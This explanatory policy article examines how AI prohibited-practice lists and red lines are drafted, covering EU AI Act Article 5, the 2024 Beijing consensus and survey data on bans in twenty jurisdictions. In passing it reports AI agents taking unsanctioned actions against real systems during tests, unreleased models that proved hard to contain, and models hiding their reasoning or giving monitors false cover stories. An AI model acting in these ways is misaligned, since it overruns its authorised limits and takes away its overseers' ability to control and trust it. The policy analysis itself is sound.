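# Banning dangerous AI capabilities: how prohibited-practice lists work and when they suit advanced AI

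## What a ban on an AI practice is, and how it differs from other rules

In AI regulation, a prohibited practice is an activity involving an AI system that a rule forbids outright. Nobody can make it lawful by obtaining a licence, testing the system or promising to be careful, unless the rule provides an exception. A prohibited-practice list collects several such bans in one text, usually with shared definitions and penalties. The usual alternative is to allow the activity but impose duties, such as testing the system, protecting it from theft or reporting accidents. Duties that grow with the risk a system poses are called graduated obligations.

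Pesticide law uses both methods. A regulator bans a compound it considers too toxic. No shop may then sell it and no farmer may spray it, even one with excellent equipment and a spotless record. A dangerous but manageable compound stays on sale under licence, and its buyers must be trained, keep to a maximum dose, stay away from streams and record each use. An inspector who finds the banned compound in a barn needs no further evidence of a breach, but with the licensed one the inspector has to judge whether the farmer took enough care.

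"Red line" is a looser term for a limit that AI systems or their users must never cross, which may be set by a statute or treaty or may only be a proposal. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions and distinguishes limits on what people do with AI from limits on how AI systems behave. For example, a law might forbid anyone to use AI for mass surveillance but leave the software capable of it, or it might require developers to build software that refuses to do it for anyone.

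An entry on a list of AI red lines is an outright ban only if the activity would remain unlawful even with adequate precautions. Some rules described as red lines are weaker than that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts California's SB 53 as part of a shift toward enforceable red lines. By its account, the law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their plans for reducing them. These are graduated obligations rather than a ban. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, 27 countries and the EU undertook to identify risk thresholds that advanced systems must not cross without effective mitigation. This is also weaker than a ban, because it allows systems to cross a threshold if effective mitigation is in place.

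### Existing bans and proposals

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a list of banned AI practices, already in force, that a drafter can copy or avoid. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the Act as the first law anywhere to set such bans. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows ten banned practices, from social scoring to sexual deepfakes. The two newest bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

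The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons under any circumstances, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). The later Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose (text published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention). Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

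In March 2024, a Beijing meeting of scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement proposes limits on self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception of a system's own designers or regulators. It is not binding, but the signatories listed on the profile page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

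### One technology under two kinds of rule

The AI Act combines bans with obligations that increase with risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sort AI systems into four tiers. Article 5 forbids practices with unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet requirements in areas such as data, human oversight and risk management. Systems in the third tier are subject to transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate the many systems in the fourth.

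Emotion recognition software, which infers feelings from biometric data such as facial expressions, falls into two of these tiers. The Act bans it in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The same product can therefore be illegal in a classroom but legal at home, where an autistic person might use it to read other people's expressions. Even for home use, its maker must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes more generally that Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies.

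The choice of tier affects both the size of the fine and how broadly a rule is read. A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says each ban should be read narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and draw the Act's highest fines. Drafters therefore probably can't rely on a ban to cover similar cases that its text doesn't mention.

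Bans and graduated rules overlap more than the pesticide comparison suggests. If a product is not intended to make sexual deepfakes, the new EU ban applies to its developer only if the product can foreseeably generate them and lacks adequate protection against doing so. This condition makes the ban somewhat like a duty of care. A graduated system can also contain a stop condition, which forbids a developer to go ahead once a model reaches a threshold (a measured level of capability or risk) without adequate safeguards. AI companies' published safety frameworks work roughly this way, requiring the company to tighten security or pause deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold. Jackson and colleagues compare these frameworks with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest instead on the claim that some risks are intolerable and that managing them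 is not enough.

### Why general-purpose models complicate a ban

A pesticide has a narrow use and a fixed composition, and a regulator can study it before it reaches a field. Much of today's AI is instead built on general-purpose models, which EU law defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different products. Such a model is a component of an AI system, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, and Article 5 is written for systems.

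EU law also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Suppose one company trains a model, a software firm builds a medical assistant on it, and a hospital offers the assistant to patients. The first two are providers and the hospital is a deployer, so a ban has to specify which of them breaks it when the assistant does something forbidden. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, although in the European Commission's view criminal activity is never purely personal.

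Most of the difficulty arises because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that can explain how a nerve agent acts on the body is useful to a student of emergency medicine but may also be useful to a poisoner. The Commission deals with this in its guidelines by asking each party to take the measures it is best placed to take. It expects the provider of a chatbot that might manipulate its users to change the design, restrict uses and add technical safeguards before release. The provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions can do less, because it may not know whether a customer is running the system in an office or has a medical reason for using it. That provider can exclude the forbidden use in its terms, explain the rule in its instructions and act when it learns of misuse, but beyond that, compliance with the ban depends on the deployer.

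Another difficulty is that developers train a model rather than program each ability into it, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Users may later find abilities that the tests missed. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with nuclear and aerospace engineering, where analysts can specify the possible failures and put bounds on them. The abilities of AI systems are open-ended, so their failures are hard to list in advance, and a technical improvement can shift the risks suddenly. A ban that names particular abilities may therefore miss one that nobody has yet seen, and a developer may learn that a model is forbidden only after training it.

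A dangerous ability also does not always lead to harm. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, because the damage depends on who uses a system, against what target and with what defences in place. Tests can indicate that an ability exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely or serious its misuse would be. This is a reason not to ban abilities as such. The argument for banning them is that some harms cannot be undone, so they must be prevented the first time. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* applies this argument to loss of human control over AI. It argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter an irreversible outcome because they come after the event, and that developers should have to prove beforehand that their systems will stay within the line.

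The essay concludes that developers probably cannot prove this for many current systems built on large language models, the models behind chat assistants. These models are too opaque to support confident guarantees, and they learn largely by imitating human behaviour, some of which is unsafe. People also search deliberately for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so a low average failure rate proves little. The essay's answer is that developers should design systems differently, much as the would-be operator of a nuclear plant must meet a safety standard whether or not it yet knows how. But an absolute ban on a behaviour, with the burden of proof on the developer, could today outlaw most general-purpose models along with their harmless uses. How far that counts against the ban depends on how bad the behaviour is.

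### Self-replication, manipulation and weapons uplift

Three capabilities come up repeatedly in proposals for red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) includes unauthorised self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction among its examples. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) groups participants' ideas into seven domains, including large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The participants did not reach full consensus.

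Autonomous self-replication is when an AI system copies itself, or creates another of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Manipulation is changing people's decisions with techniques that impair their ability to make an informed choice. Weapons uplift is how much further an AI system can get a person toward a chemical or biological weapon than other available tools can.

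Of these, only manipulation appears in Article 5, which bans it only when it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Self-replication is perhaps the easiest to define because it involves identifiable actions. Uplift is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. Jackson and colleagues say that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks a numerical threshold that would let authorities enforce it consistently. They also expect the baseline to become harder to establish as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because fewer people will be working without it.

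AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, make these questions practical. In September 2026 the same researchers wrote that current models could do sophisticated programming, find software vulnerabilities, carry out social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and execute complex plans autonomously. According to quantitative models of cyberattacks, AI can make individual steps more likely to succeed, speed up the work and open it to less skilled attackers, though the effects vary by type of attack.

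### The decisions a drafter must make

A drafter who wants to ban such a capability faces several decisions, best taken in roughly this order.

1. What to forbid. A capability ban covers what a system can do, a behaviour ban what it does by itself, a use ban what people do with it, and an outcome ban the harm that results.
2. At what stage the ban takes hold (training, release or use), and whether it binds the provider, the deployer or both.
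3. Whether the ban is absolute or conditional. A conditional ban needs wording for its conditions, which may include a safeguards condition, and any exceptions need wording as well.
4. Whether to name the forbidden things one by one or to define them by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.
5. Whether to have a ban at all. Graduated obligations with a stop condition may do the job better, but a drafter can compare the two fairly only when the ban has a wording.
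6. How others would notice a breach, which is the problem of verification, and what penalty would follow.
7. Who adopts the list and how they revise it. The EU adopted Article 5 in June 2024 and made its first additions in July 2026.

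## Choosing what to forbid, and at what stage

A legislator who wants to stop AI models from breaking into computers could ban the capability, the behaviour, the use or the outcome. Each ban would bind different people, and violations of each could be proved at a different stage.

| Type of ban | Possible wording | Whom it binds | Earliest proof of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No AI system may be able to break into a secured computer unaided. | The developer | A test before release |
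| Behaviour | No AI system may enter a computer without the owner's permission, whoever asks it to. | The developer, and perhaps the company running the system | The first time the system does it, in a test or outside |
| Use | Nobody may use an AI system to enter a computer without the owner's permission. | The user | The attempt |
| Outcome | No AI system may cause a break-in that costs its victims over €1 million. | Whoever the law makes responsible for the system | The damage, once investigators trace it to the system |

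A capability ban gives the earliest warning, since a regulator can test the model on practice computers before anyone else gets hold of it. But it also denies the tool to a security firm that a bank has hired to find holes in its defences. Hacking ability is also hard to leave out of a model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on promises that might reassure rival states, includes devastating cyberattacks among the abilities a developer could renounce. It adds that such abilities may emerge as systems become more capable in general, so keeping the promise would mean removing something nobody set out to create. Removing it could do a lot of damage to a coding model, because finding a flaw to repair it and finding one to exploit it begin with the same work.

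It is also easier to prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that gets into the practice computers has the ability, but one that fails may succeed next month with better tools or a more patient tester. The wording in the table also does not specify how well defended the computer has to be. Nearly any coding model can get into a machine whose password is "password", so the ban means little until somebody sets that standard.

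A behaviour ban lets the security firm keep its tool, as long as the tool doesn't break into machines without their owners' consent. A court can't fine a model, so the law has to name a company that is responsible for it. The ban's weakness is that the model must work out whether it has permission, and a user who wants to break into a server will claim to own it. *Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that even a developer acting in good faith would probably find it hard to build a system that has dangerous abilities but won't use them when its operator asks.

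Use bans fit most easily into existing law, because many countries already punish hacking, whatever tools are used. But these bans bind people, and an agent can now do something forbidden without anyone asking it to, which leaves no obvious offender. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers that agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The Institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

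An outcome ban would cover those cases, along with break-ins by routes that no drafter foresaw, but it applies only after the damage is done. An intrusion that an engineer stops within the hour, before it does damage, would not breach the ban, although it may be the best warning anyone gets. The authorities also have to learn of the damage, and Schwab and colleagues found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions they studied impose no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents.

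For computer break-ins, the sensible approach is probably to combine a behaviour ban on developers with the hacking laws that already bind users. A capability ban makes more sense where a single failure would be intolerable and the capability has few legitimate uses.

### From training to customers

The drafter also has to say when the ban applies. It can prohibit training a model, possessing a copy, running it in-house at the developer, releasing it, or using it as a customer. A ban that applies earlier prevents more harm but leaves the authorities with less evidence.

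Before a model is finished, a drafter can instead forbid something measurable, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power, or require developers to pause and test. One hypothetical rule in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires evaluations for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance. A ban could then forbid further training once a test finds the prohibited capability.

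Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines are an effective proposal. One thought that setting them too early could hinder beneficial development, and some expected enforcement to require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes the trade-off a drafter makes by choosing a simple rule.

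A ban on possession applies after training ends. It would cover a developer that found the forbidden ability by accident, and a thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on retaining weapons works the same way. Researchers who want to study a forbidden model or build defences against it would need an exception.

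Release is easier to police because it usually happens in public, but a ban on release alone leaves the developer free to run the model internally. This gap now matters in practice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

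A company that kept its model internal would fully comply with a release ban. It might even prefer this option, since it would keep the benefits of its best model while outsiders lost their chance to examine it. Yet Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases, a response that concerns release rather than internal use.

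The sources are anonymous, and their fears don't show how dangerous the models are, but a release ban has this gap whether or not they are right.

Drafters can accidentally leave internal use out of a ban by relying on the word "deployment". Companies speak of "internal deployment" when they run a model for their own staff, while a legislator may take deployment to mean release to the public. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 for an international agreement by the end of 2026, offers sample red lines that start at different stages. Its line on self-replication covers development and deployment. The line on weapons of mass destruction covers only deployment, and the one on cyberattacks covers the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. If a company kept a weapons-capable model for its own scientists, whether it breached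 the weapons line would depend on how a court interpreted "deployment". The campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the ambiguity is unfinished work more than a mistake.

A ban on running dangerous models internally would also stop the developer from finding out which models are dangerous, because testing a model means running it. The ban therefore has to allow tests in sealed environments, though the incidents of 2026 suggest that these are harder to seal than they might seem.

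Waiting until customers use the model avoids this difficulty but gives up the main advantage of a capability ban. By then the provider has already supplied the ability, so the authorities have to police what people do with it.

### Five red lines from Beijing

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* proposes three tests for a good red line: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that violations cause severe harm and clearly breach social norms. Universality means that the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times. The contributors, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want compliance to require substantial engineering, well beyond filtering a model's outputs.

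They concede that some of their own examples fail. Defamation law differs between countries, as do the groups that discrimination law protects. The effectiveness of advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge. A ban on break-ins does better, as long as it covers only those done without the owner's permission. Otherwise it would forbid the security firm's ordinary work and fail on universality.

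The Beijing statement deserves the same scrutiny because later proposals borrow from it. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, held the two-day meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the statement on the second day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. Each of the statement's five red lines is only a sentence or two long.

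Under the IDAIS text on replication, no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The words "able to" make this a capability ban. Copying is testable, since a copy either runs on another machine or doesn't. The statement also covers creating new systems of "similar or greater abilities", which requires a measure of ability that the text doesn't supply. "Improve" is even harder to apply. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* pointed out that even a compiler optimisation, a routine step that makes software run faster, could count as self-improvement. The phrase "approval and assistance" also leaves it unclear whether a system violates the ban if an engineer approves a copy and the system then makes it without help.

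The line on power seeking is a behaviour ban, because it concerns actions a system takes "to unduly increase its power and influence". Its key words can't be tested as written. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives two unclear cases, a persuasive answer and a system acquiring more computing power for a harmless task its user set. It suggests forbidding actions that leave the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", or adding a list of special cases. The first suggestion removes "unduly" but would cover an assistant that buys a software licence at its owner's request, if the licence is useful enough. A list of cases, such as opening accounts or renting servers without approval, would be easier to test but also easier to evade.

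The weapons line is the hardest to classify. It forbids systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", which reads as an outcome ban because it depends on a change in what people can do. But a regulator could check for that change before release by giving the system to volunteers, much as it would with a capability ban. "Substantially" has no number or baseline, the same defect that Jackson and colleagues found in "meaningful uplift". "Design" is too narrow because it doesn't cover making a known nerve agent from an old recipe. The line also mentions violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, and it isn't clear whether the drafters meant that an AI system must not violate them or must not help others to.

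The fourth line, on cyberattacks, is another capability ban. It says that no system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The statement gives no sum for "serious". A larger problem is that losses depend on the victim as much as on the model, so a lawful system could become forbidden, without changing, because a hospital had stopped updating its software. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a similar weakness where it covers discovering and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A system that pauses for one human click could also fall outside the statement's ban, because the ban covers only attacks carried out autonomously.

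The last line, on deception, is that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four. This ban protects the tests that the other four depend on, so it may be the most valuable of the five. It is also the hardest to test, since a system capable of breaching it could hide the breach from the tester. Mills reports that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Because of the word "consistently", the ban would not cover a system that misled its examiners only once, even if that was the occasion that mattered. The wording also doesn't require intent, so a system that was merely confusing might breach it.

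So three of the five lines concern capabilities, one a behaviour and one an outcome, while none restricts what people may do with AI. The statement refers to both developed and deployed systems, which leaves open the stage at which a ban would apply. The organisers' account is stricter and describes the lines as bans on the *development* of systems that can do these things. It includes seeking power among them, which turns the behaviour ban into a capability ban, so the two documents from the same meeting support different laws.

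The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and asked for methods to make the lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. They also proposed that governments register models and training runs above set thresholds of compute or capability, and that access to global markets depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit. A legislature could require registration now, without defining "unduly".

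### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

Unlike Beijing, legislatures have mostly chosen to ban uses. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU, none of which, by their criterion, hosts a developer of the most advanced models. The researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and kept 101 that bear on general-purpose AI. They recorded each relevant provision separately and asked outside experts to comment on the findings for each jurisdiction. Language models proposed much of the coding, and a researcher checked it against the source.

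Of the 127 prohibitions in the resulting dataset, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, or roughly five. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the capability bans, and the Emirati ones are mostly in ethics guidance. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None concerns offensive cyber capability, so the capability ban on break-ins in the table above has no precedent in these jurisdictions.

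Schwab and colleagues attribute the preference for banning uses to existing law. Bans cluster in fields such as children's safety and manipulation, where rules already forbid the conduct, identify the offender and provide a way to punish it, so legislators can cover the AI version with an amendment. A capability ban has no earlier law to amend and needs somebody to test models, so the rarity of such bans doesn't show that legislators considered and rejected them.

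Provisions for detecting breaches are weak, especially in the strictest rules. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 (69 percent) name no way of detecting a breach, compared with 56 percent of all 127 prohibitions. More than half of the texts that do name a method rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent identify an outside monitor. No text assigns monitoring to an AI safety institute, although eleven jurisdictions have one or a similar body.

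Absolute bans appear mainly in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which leave detection to complaints, ordinary policing or public embarrassment. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory regimes that already have inspectors. This difference comes from the type of regime, so it doesn't show that absolute wording makes a ban harder to enforce. A criminal ban on making sexual images of children with AI may name no detection method and still have police to enforce it, while an ethics charter has no such body. A drafter who wants an absolute ban can place it in a regime with inspectors.

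No prohibition in the dataset states a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Even when jurisdictions share a concern, their rules have little in common. On loss of control over AI, Emirati ethics instruments forbid systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans, while an assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models obliges developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. An inspector could check for a kill switch much more easily than for compliance with the Emirati rule.

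The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, along with defence and national security rules and companies' voluntary commitments. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions for range and say that the findings don't extend to others. The dataset generally has one record per section of a text, so the counts partly reflect how drafters divided their documents. It also has no separate category for behaviour bans. The researchers dropped the distinction between behaviours and uses because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so nearly every ban would have been classed as a ban on a use.

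Numerical thresholds in these jurisdictions trigger duties instead of bans. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea sets its figure at 10^26 and adds two conditions, so a model between the two figures falls into the EU's class but outside Korea's. Neither threshold would help much with the ban on break-ins, because the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't directly show which computers the model can get into.

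## Writing conditions and exceptions: the European Union's list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act consists mostly of conditions and exceptions. The European Commission first proposed four prohibitions, on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification by police, according to the legal study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Act passed in 2024 with eight prohibitions, and a 2026 amendment added two.

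### Three acts and eight prohibitions

Seven of the original eight prohibitions apply separately to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, traces most of the list to the EU's power over its internal market, which probably explains why the prohibitions use terms from product law.

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, "placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. The Act's list of definitions has no entry for "use".

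A ban on release alone would miss systems that a company uses only in-house, and the words "own use" partly close that gap. A Frankfurt bank that built a forbidden scoring system for its own branches would break Article 5 even if it never sold the system. An AI developer that runs an unreleased model in-house is a harder case, because the Act exempts research and development that come before supply. Relying on the model for daily coding probably counts as putting it into service, but running experiments on it probably doesn't. The use must also take place in the EU, so the rule would seldom cover an American or Chinese laboratory's internal models unless somebody used their output in the EU.

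RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, a web page on EU law, reproduces the article as it stood before the amendment. Its eight prohibitions are these:

| Point | Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Distorting people's behaviour with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
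| (c) | Social scoring | The score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or belongs to an unrelated context |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases from scraped pictures | The scraping is untargeted |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons are exempt |
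| (g) | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets is exempt |
| (h) | Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Three objectives are exempt, subject to authorisation |

An authority has to prove every condition within a prohibition. Suppose a city scores its residents on several years of library fines and noise complaints, and its housing office moves low scorers down the waiting list. The authority must show that the system evaluates people over a period of time, that it relies on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and that the score leads to worse treatment. It must also show that this treatment is either disproportionate or unrelated to the context in which the city collected the data. Library fines are unrelated to housing, but noise complaints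 are arguably relevant, so if the city dropped the fines from its formula, the case would depend on whether a lower place on the list was a disproportionate response to noise.

Each condition protects some lawful practice, but it also lets a supplier redesign a product to avoid the ban. The clearest example is the word "solely" in point (d), which exempts police software that weighs evidence linking a suspect to a crime. A vendor whose software predicts crime from personality profiles could add one other type of data and argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on the profile. A court might reject that argument, but the vendor can sell the product until one does. Similarly, a company could start from a long list of names and argue that its scraping is not "untargeted" under point (e).

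### How the police exception grew

Point (h) forbids only the use of real-time biometric identification, so a company may still sell the equipment. The ban also covers systems with a short delay, so police can't avoid it by delaying the video a few seconds. It doesn't cover searches of recorded footage or shops that scan their customers, although other rules may restrict both.

The exemptions cover three objectives. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in certain listed crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

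Suppose police want to scan the faces at a railway station to find an abducted girl. Their country must already have a law that authorises such searches. The police force must have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority then has to approve this search, with limits on its duration, its area and the people it covers. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and no one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on its output alone. Police must also notify two national authorities, which report to the Commission every year.

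In an emergency, police can start using the system before registering it and before anyone has approved the search, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

These rules take up six of the eight paragraphs in the original article. They have turned a ban into something close to a permit system, in which any police force that meets the requirements can use the forbidden practice. Whether this was a good compromise depends on how often police use the exception, and the drafters provided for evidence by requiring the Commission to publish yearly reports on the searches. They also chose a good default, because a country that passes no law on the subject keeps the full ban, so a government has to act in public before its police can use the exception.

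A ban on dangerous AI capabilities would face the same pressure. If it covered models that can break into computers, intelligence services and security firms would soon request exemptions, and each request might look reasonable by itself. Drafters can prepare for this by including a permit procedure from the start, with refusal as the default and a published count of permits granted.

### Exclusions and official guidance

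Some activities fall outside the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that these general exclusions apply to the prohibited practices too.

The exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes covers private contractors as well as armies, but only when a system is exclusively for those purposes. A contractor may therefore sell a social scoring system to an army for purely military use, but selling the same system to a housing office would fall under Article 5. A second exclusion covers systems that exist solely for scientific research. A third covers all research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except tests in real-world conditions.

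If the EU added self-replication to Article 5, these limits would apply to the new ban too. A company could train a self-replicating model and study it in a closed laboratory, and a defence ministry could commission one. The research exclusion would let developers find out what their models can do, which any ban on a capability has to allow. But it would not protect against a model that escaped during testing, and in 2026 agents have already acted against real systems during tests.

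The European Commission published its guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes them as non-binding. They were still a draft, which the Commission planned to adopt formally once it had translations into all EU languages. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says they run to well over 100 pages. The article they explain is about four pages long.

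The guidelines refine the meaning of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and they define "use" and "national security", which the Act leaves undefined, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Commission also expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards. The original Article 5 didn't mention this expectation, so a provider could learn of it only from the guidelines, which don't bind the courts.

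### The amendment of 2026

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The EU's Digital Services Act governs online platforms and search engines, so it can cover an image generator built into a social network. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that it doesn't cover a standalone app. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported an addition to Article 5 in its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) because existing law dealt mainly with the spread of such pictures.

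The addition came in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that the Council approved it on 29 June and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, and providers had until 2 December to comply with the new bans.

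Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless that person has explicitly consented to the material's creation. The person must look or sound realistic, but the scene need not, so a believable nude image of an identifiable person on the moon would count, but a cartoon wouldn't. A separate paragraph exempts edits that don't make existing material more revealing, such as changing the background.

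Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, which it defines by reference to an earlier directive. It has no consent condition, but it does allow for a "without right" defence under national law, which protects police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation, mention such testing only in connection with point (bb), so anyone testing a released image generator for adult deepfakes would be wise to use photographs of consenting volunteers.

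Neither point would work as it stands. Almost any capable image model can produce a nude, and read literally, the two points might outlaw them all. The new paragraph 1a therefore narrows the ban for providers. An authority that wants to stop a provider from supplying a system has to work through these questions:

1. Is the forbidden material the system's intended purpose? If so, supply is unlawful, and no safeguard can rescue it.
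2. If not, is the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification? If it isn't, supply is lawful.
3. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material, and can the provider correct misuse that it sees or hears about? Supply is unlawful if either is missing.

The only test for deployers is whether they used the system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that generates a nude by accident doesn't break the ban, even if its software had no safeguards.

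Recital 12 explains how the European Parliament and Council understood these tests. The ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, so it isn't a capability ban. A system's capabilities are still among the facts that make an outcome foreseeable. The recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is weaker than the one in the article's own paragraph, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. A recital guides interpretation but can't override the article, so a provider whose filter stops most attempts can't be sure it has done enough.

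### Three products under the new wording

AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that the tools people use to make sexual deepfakes range from apps that advertise this use to general face-swapping software. The prohibition's wording works much better for some of these tools than for others.

**A nudification app.** Suppose an app promises to undress anyone in a photograph. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its advertising, instructions and technical documents, so the promise alone is enough for the ban to apply. If the provider then renamed the app a "virtual wardrobe" and deleted the promise, the app would still fail the other test if it produced nudes of identifiable people on request and had no safeguards. The two tests work well together because a provider can change its advertising much more easily than what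 its product does.

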